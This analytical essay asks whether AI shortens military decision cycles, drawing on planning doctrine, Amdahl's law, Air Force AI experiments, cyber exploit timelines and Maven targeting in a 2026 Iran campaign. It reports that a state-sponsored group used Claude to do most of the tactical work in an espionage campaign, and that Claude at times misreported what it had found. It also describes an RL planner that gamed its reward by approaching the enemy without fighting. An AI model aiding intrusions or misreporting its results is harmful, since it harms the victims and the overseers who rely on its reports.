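US Army staffs plan with the military decision-making process, which has seven steps: receive the mission, analyse it, develop possible courses of action, war-game them, compare them, get the commander's approval for one, and write the order. The Joint Chiefs describe nearly the same steps for air planning. They define war-gaming as a recorded "what if" session of actions and reactions, and tell planners to adapt it to the time available. The process therefore has no standard length, and a staff may spend weeks on it before a war but only a few hours during one. In wartime, the commander can save time by asking for a single course of action.

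Under Army doctrine, a headquarters should use no more than a third of the available time and leave two-thirds to its subordinates, who also need to plan and prepare. If a division receives orders to attack in 72 hours, it takes 24 hours and leaves 48 to its brigades. Each brigade takes 16 and leaves 32 to its battalions, which take nearly 11 and leave about 21 to their companies.

The rule derives the time used from the time available, so a division that planned for 24 hours had 72 available but may not have needed all 24. The enemy may have set the 72-hour deadline, or a superior may have chosen a convenient morning. Even when the enemy sets the deadline, planning times rarely shrink to the length of an engagement. With 12 hours to go instead of 72, the division gets four hours to plan and a company gets about 70 minutes. That is tight for making a plan from nothing, but probably long enough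 to examine a plan that AI software has drafted and find a reason to reject it.

The rule also shows that a slow headquarters leaves less time for the units below it. If the division in the first example takes 48 hours instead of 24, the brigades and everyone below them have to share the remaining 24. Speeding up a divisional staff can be worthwhile for that reason alone, whatever the enemy is doing.

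### What governments wait for

Strategic decisions have no standard cycle, and even within one crisis, such as the Gulf War, they can take very different lengths of time. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Saudi Arabia agreed within days to receive American forces, and the first US fighters arrived less than a week after the invasion. The war to drive Iraq out began on 17 January 1991, 168 days after the invasion.

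Deliberation took up only part of those 168 days. The United States had to move about half a million troops and their supplies to the Gulf, and assemble and hold together a coalition that included Arab states. It sought legal authority from the UN Security Council, which on 29 November gave Iraq until 15 January to leave. Congress voted for war only on 12 January, after a debate in which many members wanted to give sanctions longer to work. Washington also had to learn what Iraq intended. Before the invasion, officials had seen Iraqi troops gathering at the border, but many thought Iraq was bluffing. As late as 9 January, the US secretary of state met the Iraqi foreign minister in Geneva to find out whether Iraq would withdraw.

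Both durations are time used. The time available to defend Saudi Arabia seemed to be days, because Iraqi tanks could have driven on to the Saudi oil fields and nobody in Washington knew whether they would. Freeing Kuwait had no clear deadline until the Security Council set one, and how much longer the coalition could have waited is still a matter of opinion. Faster software might have sped up the scheduling of shipments, but it could hardly have sped up the ships or the votes. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article on AI and mission command, similarly argues that intelligence at the strategic level depends less on speed than on recognising patterns across political, economic and military signs.

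An enemy can still set a strategic deadline. Major John Bolen of the US Army writes in *Achtung—Swarm!* (2025) that America's adversaries hope for a *fait accompli*, a victory they complete before the United States and its allies can gather enough forces to respond. Suppose an invader needs 14 days to take an island and a relief force needs 21 days to sail there. By the formula above, the time available is 14 − 21 = −7 days. The government would have to order the fleet to sail a week before the invasion. No gain in decision speed after the first shot makes up for that, whereas stationing forces closer might. (Warning of a nuclear attack is a different case, since it may leave a president only minutes.)

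### When the slower headquarters loses

A defender of the speed argument could answer that this arithmetic assumes commanders know their deadlines, which they often don't, and that a headquarters that takes its time tends to learn its deadline too late. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) says that commanders who consistently make "appropriate decisions faster than their opponents" can dictate the tempo.

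The French defeat of 1940, which Barry and his colleagues use as a warning about slow leaders, supports this. By the evening of 13 May, German infantry had crossed the river Meuse at Sedan, but their tanks were still waiting on the other side for engineers to finish a bridge. The French corps commander ordered his infantry and tank reserves to counterattack. Their commanders spent the night moving up along crowded roads and waiting for further orders, and the attack began at about half past seven the next morning. By then German tanks were crossing the bridge, and they broke the attack within hours. After that there was little to stop them from driving west towards the Channel.

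The French had one night, a limit set by the German engineers. They used about twelve hours, which was too many. If a machine had recommended the counterattack at eight in the evening, a French general could have spent an hour checking the plan for faults and still left the troops most of the night to move. He needed working communications and subordinates who would attack without waiting for the next order.

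The stronger part of the objection, the uncertainty, remains. No French officer could know when the first tank would cross, so it made sense to hurry. A commander who doesn't know the deadline should work from an early estimate, but for a tank crossing even that is a matter of hours, because engineers can't build a bridge in seconds.

Armies have met this problem before. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* traces mission command to nineteenth-century Prussian generals, who delegated when they found that long distances and faster movement had made it impossible to direct a battle from the centre. The Air Force now similarly recommends that senior commanders give subordinates authority in advance for use under stated conditions, though it admits that it still prefers control through one central headquarters.

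Commanders have to make some decisions before the fighting starts. Bolen reports that in the first 15 minutes of its 2020 war with Armenia, Azerbaijan destroyed half of the Armenian air defences and 40 per cent of the artillery. It used remotely piloted biplanes to provoke the air-defence crews into switching on their radars and firing, then struck the positions they had revealed. Those percentages seem high for 15 minutes, but even if the true losses were lower, a headquarters that began to deliberate at the first explosion would have saved very little. Armenian commanders could have saved more by deciding before the war where to hide the launchers and when crews should leave their radars off.

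The table lists the main decisions and their durations. Where a row gives the time until impact, the time available for deciding is that time minus the time the defence takes to work.

| Decision | Duration | Available or used | What sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to fire at a low missile flying at 300 m/s | About 92 seconds to impact | Available | The radar horizon and the missile's speed |
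| Whether to fire at a low missile flying at 1,000 m/s | About 28 seconds to impact | Available | The radar horizon and the missile's speed |
| Whether to fire at the Tornado, 2003 | 60 seconds, according to The Times | Available, had it been a missile | The computer's mistaken classification |
| When to turn on a ship's automatic mode | Usually hours | Available | When the ship comes within enemy range |
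| Whether to redirect aircraft to a new target | Minutes at the fastest, including the strike | Used | How near the aircraft are, and who may redirect them |
| What goes into an air tasking order | 72 to 96 hours | Used | Preparing aircraft, distance and the staff's schedule |
| How a division will attack in 72 hours | 24 hours | Used | The one-third rule and the hour of the attack |
| Whether and how to counterattack at Sedan, 1940 | One night; about 12 hours | Available; used | German bridge-building; French orders and roads |
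| Whether to send fighters to Saudi Arabia, 1990 | Less than a week, including the flight | Used | Saudi consent and fear of an Iraqi advance |
| Whether to go to war over Kuwait, 1990–91 | 168 days | Used | Shipping, allies, the Security Council, Congress and Iraq's replies |
| Whether to relieve an island (invented example) | Minus 7 days | Available | The invader's speed and the length of the voyage |

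## Calculate how much a faster step shortens the whole decision

A headquarters that takes three days over a decision spends them on many different steps, and speeding up one step leaves the others as long as they were. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, described the same problem in 1967, when engineers hoped to speed up computers by adding processors. Extra processors help only with the part of a program that they can share, and the rest soon takes up most of the running time. Amdahl's law, as engineers now call it, applies to any process whose steps follow one another. If a share p of the process runs s times faster, the whole runs

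1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Here 1 − p is the part that takes as long as before, and p/s is what remains of the part that got faster. Suppose one step takes a tenth of the total time, so p is 0.1. Even if that step becomes instantaneous, the whole process runs only 1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11 times faster.

### A 72-hour cycle with assumed shares

Picture a cycle that starts with a commander's guidance and ends when the strikes take effect. Its 72 hours match the usual length of the US air tasking cycle, but the division below is an assumption, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple:

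- 40 hours of staff work, such as analysing targets, comparing options and writing the order
- 10 hours of review and approval by the commander, lawyers and allies
- 20 hours in which crews prepare the aircraft, plan their missions and fly
- 2 hours of sensing and firing

Suppose new sensors and weapons cut the last item to nothing. Its share p is 2/72, or about 0.028, so the cycle runs about 1.03 times faster and takes 70 hours. Now keep the old weapons and suppose that AI does all the staff work ten times faster. This time p is 40/72, or about 0.556:

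1 ÷ (0.444 + 0.0556) ≈ 2

The staff work shrinks from 40 hours to 4, which cuts the whole cycle from 72 hours to 36. AI planning can therefore shorten the command cycle far more than faster weapons can. That makes planning software a better example than missiles for anyone arguing that command is speeding up.

| Change to the assumed cycle | Hours it now takes | Times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and firing take no time | 70 | 1.03 |
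| Half the staff work runs ten times faster | 54 | 1.33 |
| All the staff work runs three times faster | 45 | 1.59 |
| All the staff work runs ten times faster, but people need 6 more hours to check it | 42 | 1.71 |
| All the staff work runs ten times faster | 36 | 2 |
| All the staff work takes no time | 32 | 2.25 |

Making the step instantaneous instead of ten times faster saves only another four hours, because the approvals, preparation and flying still take just as long. The row with extra checking is probably a more realistic picture of the tenfold gain, since software that drafts plans quickly also gives people more to read.

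Amdahl's law assumes that steps don't overlap, but in a real headquarters some do. If ground crews need 20 hours to get the aircraft ready, and the staff spend 12 of those hours drawing maps for the pilots, software that draws the maps in one hour won't make the aircraft take off any sooner. It helps to check whether anyone was waiting for a tool's output before crediting it with the hours it saves.

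### Where the saved hours go

Saving 36 hours shortens the decision without changing how long the enemy will wait, so a commander who already had enough time now has more. Suppose strikes must take effect before an enemy column reaches a river crossing in 48 hours. The old cycle misses the deadline by a day. With instantaneous weapons, it still misses by 22 hours. With AI doing the staff work, it finishes 12 hours early. The commander can add those 12 hours to the 10 she already had for reviewing the plan, which would otherwise have come too late to use.

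She could also use the hours to strike sooner and start her next move earlier, which leaves the enemy's staff less time to respond. The enemy can do the same to her. If both sides get down to 36 hours and neither wants to be slower, each commander still has 10 hours for review and approval, because the 36 hours include them.

But those 10 hours of review have gone from 14 per cent of the cycle to 28 per cent, so a staff officer looking for the next saving will notice them. The Cipher Brief makes a similar point about the OODA loop, that AI can cut the time for observing and orienting to almost nothing, but as long as a person decides, that step runs at human speed and limits the whole loop. Amdahl's law supports this, and each improvement elsewhere will make the human step look more like the problem, but that doesn't mean anyone has to remove it. Cutting review to nothing in this example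 would shorten the cycle from 36 hours to 26, and whether saving those 10 hours is worth leaving the plan unexamined depends on what happens in them.

### What the Air Force measured

The tenfold gain was an assumption. The best-known evidence for gains of that size comes from three experiments the US Air Force held in Las Vegas in 2025, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each, programmers from private companies and the Air Force spent two weeks building software for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets during a fight. The programmers then tested the software with the managers in simulated combat.

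The first experiment, in April, concerned a force's options for dealing with something it had spotted, from attacking it to rescuing it. According to an official release, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), US and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with software from five teams. With the software, their average decision time fell to a seventh. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error".

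The sevenfold figure is for people and software working together, so it includes any time people spent on the software's answers. That makes it more useful than a figure for the software alone. But the battle managers always did the run without software first, so some of the gain may come from practice, though practice alone is very unlikely to have made them seven times faster in two weeks. The release doesn't give the number of battle managers or their average times in minutes.

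The second experiment, in July, focused on choosing the best available weapon for a target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that software from seven teams produced recommendations in under ten seconds, gave 30 times as many options as people working alone, and was about as accurate as they were.

Other officials' figures are hard to reconcile with these. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, recalled that the software produced ten options in about 8 seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes. That would make the software 120 times faster. But in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme,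 said it was 16 times faster. An airman quoted in the same article put his own run without AI at about ten minutes. The officials may have been describing different companies' tools or counting different things. Until the Air Force publishes the data, these ratios are only rough estimates of a large gain.

The third experiment, in September, extended the comparison to whole courses of action, meaning sequences of moves with everything that supports them, such as a bomber's route together with its refuelling and the jamming of enemy radars. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people from the United States, Canada and Britain typically needed about 19 minutes, and that 48 per cent of their options were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options were viable.

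Those percentages compare the best of several tools with typical people, and the conditions favoured the software. Ohlund explained these conditions in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers used unclassified stand-ins for the real data. They deliberately gave the battle managers unfamiliar problems, about 20 pages of new material and one hour, and put them under stress. The material was new to the software too, but the software retained all of it, and the company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. Someone would also have to do that preparation in a war, and the one minute doesn't include it.

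Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. The steps surely don't all take equally long, but if they did, making one of them 19 times faster would make the whole process only about 1.08 times faster.

### Whether anyone had time to check

In the July experiment, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 solutions and three minutes per problem, or about 0.6 seconds per solution, which is too fast for anyone to review them all. The programs ranked their solutions by how well they fitted the commander's intent, so a battle manager could look at only the first few, but the ranking would then determine which solutions she sees.

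Some of the recommendations she sees will be wrong. The Department of War says that in one case a single change would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to over 90. As an example of an error, Claude told The War Zone that the software had recommended a heat-seeking weapon for a target under cloud. An experienced battle manager might catch that in seconds if she knows about the cloud.

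Checking an AI plan takes knowledge as much as time. The July scenario included Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers and satellites, and Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. If he doesn't know what a destroyer can do, he may not be able to reject a bad plan for using one, however long he studies it. The speed of the fighting doesn't cause this problem, and training would help more than a later deadline.

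In the September experiment, planning time fell from 19 minutes to one, which left 18 minutes to check each plan if the crew kept to the old pace. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions" and said they gave her team a starting point to build from, so people did change what the software gave them. But the published results don't include how long they spent on this or how many faulty plans they missed. A better test would be to mix known bad plans in with good ones and count how many the crews catch at different time limits. That would measure review time directly, which none of the published speed figures do.

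The Air Force has since joined the three steps together, in an experiment of May 2026 called MASH. One officer, Captain Adam Sochia, says in Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, that his team needed 50 minutes to an hour for one assignment before it had the tool, and could do five or six with it in the same time. This fits the earlier results, and it counts for a little more because a chain of three steps is closer to a whole decision. It is still one man's impression after a week of practice. Ohlund described the analysis of the data as still under way in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. He also pointed out that battle managers have no authority to order a space or cyber attack. They prepare options for a general who does, so a faster tool gets the options to the general sooner but leaves the general's own decision as long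 as it was. (A later release, Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no times at all.)

### An attack by ten soldiers

A squad leader planning an attack is at the other end of the scale. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes the first results from a tool that the US Army Cyber Institute at West Point is developing for such leaders. The tool copies the leader's map, route and expected enemy into a combat simulator. It can then run the leader's plan or look for a better one by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions at random and increasingly repeats those that score higher.

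Corbett tested the search for better plans on one mission, in which about ten soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad of the same size in a model of a training village in California. He ran it on a desktop computer costing $4,000 to $5,000, with the simulator at 50 times normal speed, and set a limit of six hours because small units often have about that long to plan. He trained five versions of the software, and each finished within the limit, taking between 155 and 229 minutes, but none learned to win the mission.

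The software earned points for killing enemy soldiers and a very small reward each time it moved closer to them. The three highest-scoring versions averaged no kills and no losses, so their points could only have come from moving closer. They had apparently learned to approach the enemy without fighting. Corbett attributes the failure to the software settling too early on routes that were good but not the best. He now thinks reinforcement learning alone is unlikely to work for small units in the time they have. He wants to start the search from the leader's own plan instead of from random moves, but hasn't tested that yet.

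This experiment had no human planners to compare with, and Corbett has not yet run the study that will measure how much time and effort the tool saves a leader. No version produced a plan worth checking, but a squad leader would have had time to check one. The slowest version left 131 minutes of the six hours, and the fastest left 205.

Together, these experiments make it likely that AI can cut the drafting of a tactical option from many minutes to one or less, at least when somebody has prepared the data. They don't show that it can do 40 hours of headquarters work in four. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, divide planning into analysing the mission, developing courses of action, analysing them and choosing one, and note that public tests of systems covering the whole process remain limited. If drafting options takes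 8 of the 40 hours and AI makes it instantaneous, the 72-hour cycle falls to 64. The software is improving quickly and the cycle may soon fall well below 64 hours, but anyone who claims that it has should specify which of the 40 hours of work AI has eliminated.

### Why cyber campaigns are slower than cyber attacks

If fast tactics forced fast command, the effect should be easiest to see in cyber operations, where a program can copy a file or lock an account in well under a second. Jason Healey, Robert Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog collected 48 statements about the character of cyber conflict from official documents and academic work, without judging their truth. Two of the statements are that cyber conflict moves at network speed tactically and that it is slower at the operational and strategic levels. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, considers how AI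 might change each of the 48 and calls his answers preliminary.

Lohn finds that even at the tactical level, AI would speed up some tasks much more than others. Scanning a network or changing a permission is already so quick that AI will hardly improve it, and a large neural network is slow compared with ordinary software. Attackers may also limit their speed deliberately, because sudden bursts of activity can give them away. But some tactical work, such as finding a flaw in a program or writing the code that exploits it, takes people a long time, and AI could speed that up a great deal. By Amdahl's law, speeding up these tasks would also shorten the whole process the most, because they take the most time.

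Operations and strategy are slower because people and bureaucracies have to weigh complicated concerns. Lohn expects that delegating more decisions to machines would reduce some of that delay, but he doubts that even delegating everything to superhuman machines would remove it. The people with a stake in a cyber operation want different things and often haven't said what they want, so whoever decides has to find out first.

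Suppose a military command can shut down an enemy's air-defence network with one keystroke. An intelligence agency may be reading messages on that network and would lose its source. The attack may pass through servers in an allied country whose government hasn't agreed to it. The air force may want the shutdown on Thursday, when its bombers arrive, because the enemy could repair the network by then if the attack happened today. An AI system with complete data on the network would still have no information about how much the agency values its source, and the agency may not know until somebody asks. The system could send the question in a second, but the agency might take a week to answer.

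Software could ask all the stakeholders at once, or collect their answers months in advance, which would probably help in foreseeable cases. It would help less when the stakeholders disagree, because somebody has to settle the disagreement, and few ministries would accept a machine's ruling on whose interests should give way. Lohn adds that rivals may delegate such decisions to machines anyway because they fear each other, which would speed up the decisions without removing the reasons for the delay.

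Lohn also expects bureaucracy to slow defenders more than attackers. A defender may need approval to wipe an infected computer, while a criminal gang can act without approval. He notes that organisations can delegate authority for such tactical decisions, but that the technical and legal risks may not always be acceptable. He therefore thinks some of the delay may remain even with very fast AI.

### How fast attackers exploit new flaws

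Figures in The Cipher Brief seem to leave defenders no time for any of this. It reports that the mean time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first observed exploitation fell to a year around 2021, a month in 2025, and a day in 2026. It forecasts a mean of one hour before the end of 2026 and one minute by 2028. The figures come from the Zero Day Clock, a website that Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking* credits to Sergej Epp, Sysdig's security chief.

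The clock takes the earliest date one of its sources recorded an exploit for a flaw and subtracts the date the flaw appeared in a public US database. It includes only flaws known to have been exploited. Resilient Cyber puts their number at 3,515, which jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026) criticises as a tiny fraction of all flaws. The average therefore measures how soon attackers used these flaws, not how likely they are to use a given new one.

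Part of the decline also arises because recent flaws have had less time to be first exploited. A flaw from 2018 has had eight years, while a flaw from June 2026 has had about four months. Any slow exploits of recent flaws haven't happened yet, so they can't raise the average. StackHawk, a security company that takes the trend seriously, also cautions that 2026 is a partial year.

The forecasts of an hour and a minute are even weaker. According to the Zero Day Clock's notes on its method, some sources record only the date of an exploit, which is too coarse to distinguish an hour from a minute. The forecasts also come from an exponential curve that falls by the same percentage every year, so it will eventually pass one hour and then one minute regardless of what attackers do.

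The median is more informative than the mean here, because a few extreme cases barely affect it. It fell from 771 days in 2018 to 84 days in 2021, according to Resilient Cyber, and to zero by 2023, according to StackHawk. In calculating its medians, the Zero Day Clock counts the time as zero when attackers used a flaw before it was disclosed. So in recent years, at least half of the exploited flaws had been used by the day of disclosure. Installing patches without human review couldn't have protected the first victims, because nobody had told them there was anything to patch. Other organisations may still have had days or weeks, since the clock stops at the first known exploit anywhere, not at an attack on their own network.

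Other errors make exploitation look slower than it is. Governments and criminals don't announce their methods, and Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI* quotes the clock's researchers warning that private exploits may exist earlier than the public ones they track. Google's threat analysts, using different data, also found fast attacks on flaws that were already public. StackHawk gives their figures as 12 per cent within a day of the repair's release, 29 per cent within a week and 56 per cent within a month. So the trend towards faster exploitation is probably real. But on Google's figures, an hour of human review would seldom let an attack come before the repair, while a month of delay often would.

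The hour of review may not even delay the repair. Lohn notes that the users of a network may tolerate a restart only once a day. If a repair needs a restart and the next one is at midnight, an engineer who spends an hour of the afternoon examining the repair delays nothing. If she is asleep and the request waits until morning, the repair is delayed by a day, which the organisation could prevent with a night shift. Sometimes attackers will already be at work and a known repair can't wait for a person to review it. A defender may then have good reason to let software install it. That decision concerns one machine or one network. How a government responds to whoever carried out the attack is a separate decision, and the repair time doesn't include it.

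### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

The best public example of how the work divides in practice is in Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). It describes a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used the company's AI model, Claude, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, such as searching networks for weaknesses, writing exploits and sorting stolen data, often at several requests a second.

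People still made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. They chose the targets and approved the move from looking around a network to breaking into it, the use of stolen passwords, and what data to take. A human team would have made more decisions, but these included the ones that set the campaign's aims and risks. People also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret.

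Anthropic's percentages describe effort, not time, and outside researchers complained that it published few technical details they could check. But if we assume that the AI's share of the work would have taken a human team 80 to 90 per cent of its time, and that the AI did it instantly, then by Amdahl's law the campaign would be 5 to 10 times faster. To go any faster, the people would have to speed up their own part. Newer models may need people less. The Cipher Brief cites Anthropic's description of a later model, Mythos, that can find and exploit unknown flaws with little or no human input. Such a model would do more of the breaking in, but somebody in the group would still have to decide which government to spy on and whether the secrets were worth the risk of getting caught.

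## Check whether the number of targets is the source of the pressure

The group behind that espionage campaign kept a handful of decisions for people and left the rest to software. A military that wants a person to approve every strike can't limit human decisions this way, because each target its software finds adds another approval. These approvals can fill a commander's day even if none is urgent, as they did for the commander with the depots, who spent ten hours on sixty strikes. The numbers were much larger in the US campaign against Iran in 2026.

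### Latency and throughput

Engineers distinguish the *latency* of a process, the time one item takes from start to finish, from its *throughput*, the number of items it finishes in a given period. A bakery may need three hours to turn flour into a loaf and still produce 200 loaves an hour, because it has 600 in progress at any moment:

items in progress = throughput × latency

A deadline for a single target limits latency, the time one decision can take. If a missile launcher will drive off in ten minutes, somebody has to approve the strike before then, and a second approver doesn't help. When there are many targets, the problem is throughput, the number of decisions people can make in the time available. If strikes on 1,000 warehouses need approval by Friday, a second approver halves the work for the first.

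Officials often cite the number of targets and the speed of targeting together. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee that AI tools had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran and to compress targeting timelines "from days into seconds". The first figure measures throughput, while the second measures latency. The whole process can't take seconds, since a Tomahawk cruise missile needs about half an hour to travel 500 kilometres. Later in the same testimony, Stanley says that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region fell from weeks to hours, which is probably a better guide to the whole process (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026).

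### How Maven builds a target list

The United States began the campaign, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026 and halted it for a ceasefire after 38 days. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran it, used the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by Palantir. The most detailed account of how CENTCOM used the system is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times and based on interviews with unnamed officials.

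Maven combines more than 150 data inputs. Its software can detect objects in satellite images and drone video, and it gathers information about a site from various intelligence sources. Staff use it to rank potential targets, and officials said it also helped them choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). People then review the result, traditionally including imagery specialists, lawyers and operational commanders. In earlier wars, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and check how each one served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of that work in several minutes.

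Tech Brew reports that identifying targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 2,000 intelligence analysts and that AI apparently helps reduce this to about 20 people. Stanley makes a similar contrast with Iraq and Afghanistan, where "scaling operations meant scaling people". But Maven has changed this mainly for finding targets. If a person still has to examine each target, twice as many targets take twice as many hours to examine. The pressure then moves from the analysts who find targets to the people who approve them.

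### What the 1,000 and the 13,000 count

A *target* is whatever a force wants to affect, such as a naval compound. An *aim point* is the exact spot a weapon should hit, and a compound may contain many. A *strike* can mean one weapon's impact or a whole attack. If a force fires two missiles at each of six buildings in a compound, it has attacked one target at six aim points with twelve missiles.

The official figures are counts of targets. *'Just Beginning'* (2026), a report on the Pentagon's briefing of 2 March, says US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 6 April, lists over 13,000 "targets struck". Press reports soon used the second figure for strikes as well. Defense One's *Hegseth declares 'decisive military victory' in Iran* (2026) reports 13,000 strikes, and Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for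 AI* uses both "airstrikes" and "targets" for the same total. Many targets need more than one weapon, so the number of aim points was probably well above 13,000.

The meaning of the first number has also changed. Kane and Chaudhry write that CENTCOM used Anthropic's model Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The number in the briefing was of targets that US forces *struck* in that time. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the operation followed "months, and in some cases, years, of deliberate planning" against this set of targets, according to the Department of War. So the software may have ranked the targets quickly, but it probably did not find most of them that day.

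Kane and Chaudhry also cite a book, *Project Maven*, for the claim that the programme has accelerated targeting to 5,000 targets in a day. CENTCOM's totals don't suggest that US forces struck targets at that rate in Iran. *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) gives about 6,000 targets, and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) gives over 11,000. The average daily rate was lower after day 13 than before it. The 5,000 figure is therefore best read as a claim about what the software could process.

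### How many reviewers it takes

A day has 86,400 seconds, so a single person who had to approve 1,000 targets in a day would have 86 seconds for each, without sleeping. Put that way, the case for deferring to the machine looks overwhelming. But nothing requires the reviewer to be one person. The number of reviewers who must be on duty at any moment is

(targets per day × minutes of review per target) ÷ 1,440

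where 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day. If each review takes ten minutes, 1,000 targets take 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours of work. That is seven reviewers on duty around the clock, or 21 people in eight-hour shifts. For 5,000 targets a day, it is 35 on duty and 105 people in all.

| Period | Targets struck per day, roughly | On duty at 10 minutes each | On duty at 1 hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
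| Day 1 | 1,000 | 7 | 42 |
| Days 2 to 13 | 420 | 3 | 18 |
| Days 14 to 29 | 310 | 3 | 13 |
| Days 30 to 38 | 220 | 2 | 10 |
| The claimed 5,000 a day | 5,000 | 35 | 209 |

Ten minutes per target is an assumption, and checking a building in a town may take closer to an hour. At an hour each, 1,000 targets a day would require about 42 people on duty at any time, which is a small number for a headquarters fighting a war with aircraft carriers and strategic bombers. Just Security describes 1,000 targets a day as ten times what the US military could process before Maven, and asks how much scrutiny anyone could realistically have applied. The answer depends on how many people the military assigned to the job, and officials in the Bloomberg investigation say it cut some of those staff.

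Seven reviewers would be busy 99 per cent of the time, so they could rarely clear a backlog. If targets arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, the standard formula for queues gives a long-run average wait of nearly three hours. With nine reviewers, the average wait falls to under two minutes. A three-hour wait matters little if the target is a bunker, but it may be far too long if the target is a launcher on a lorry.

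### Fixed targets and fleeting ones

Most of the targets in Iran were of the first sort, or at least the military knew of them in advance. According to LatestLY, Caine said on 8 April that more than 4,000 of the more than 13,000 targets were "dynamic", meaning that they emerged in real time. That leaves about 9,000 that planners could have examined before the aircraft took off.

A staff can review planned targets before the bombing starts, so it doesn't have to keep pace with the bombers. Suppose it spreads its review of 1,000 targets over the 30 days before a war. That is about 33 a day, and at ten minutes each, one person could review them in under six hours. Some of those reviews will be out of date by the time the war starts, so the staff should recheck the targets just before then. At two minutes per target with a fresh satellite image, three people could do this in about 11 hours. The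 bombers can then strike all 1,000 in a day without anyone having to approve one every 86 seconds.

Dynamic targets are different because each may have its own deadline. At a Pentagon briefing transcribed by Iran Watch, the speaker described a dynamic strike as one in which the pilot gets a new target during the flight, and reported 200 of them in a single night. At ten minutes each, reviewing those targets would take 33 hours, which four people could manage in a ten-hour night. But if a launcher will stay put for 15 minutes and the nearest aircraft needs eight minutes to hit it, the reviewer has only seven. A ten-minute review would take too long, no matter how many other reviewers were available.

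How often that happened isn't public. The briefing's definition depends on when the pilot hears of the target, so some of the 4,000 may have been buildings that would still have been there a week later.

### The strike on the school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, by the Los Angeles Times' count. Other reports give totals above 170. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the Guard's navy still used other buildings on the same block.

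The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found that US forces carried out the strike by mistake. CENTCOM officers had created the coordinates from outdated data that the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied. In September, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to call the attack a war crime and concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target.

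The data was very old. Commercial satellite images show a wall between the school and the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. A US analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The site was therefore entered into Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day.

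So AI was part of the process that led to the strike, though no public evidence shows that it created the error. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, because staff could have relied on the software for a check it wasn't making.

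The officials also blamed the rush to finalise targets and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. They didn't single out one cause, and they spoke anonymously about a report the Pentagon hasn't released. Senior officials want to withhold it until after the US elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Three senators have asked inspectors general to investigate AI's role, but Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that their letter relies on public reports and doesn't independently confirm them.

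### What the reviewers need

Seven reviewers with ten minutes each would have saved the school only if they could do something that the existing chain of reviewers didn't. Human approval was already part of the process. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, said during the war that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, DefenseScoop reported.

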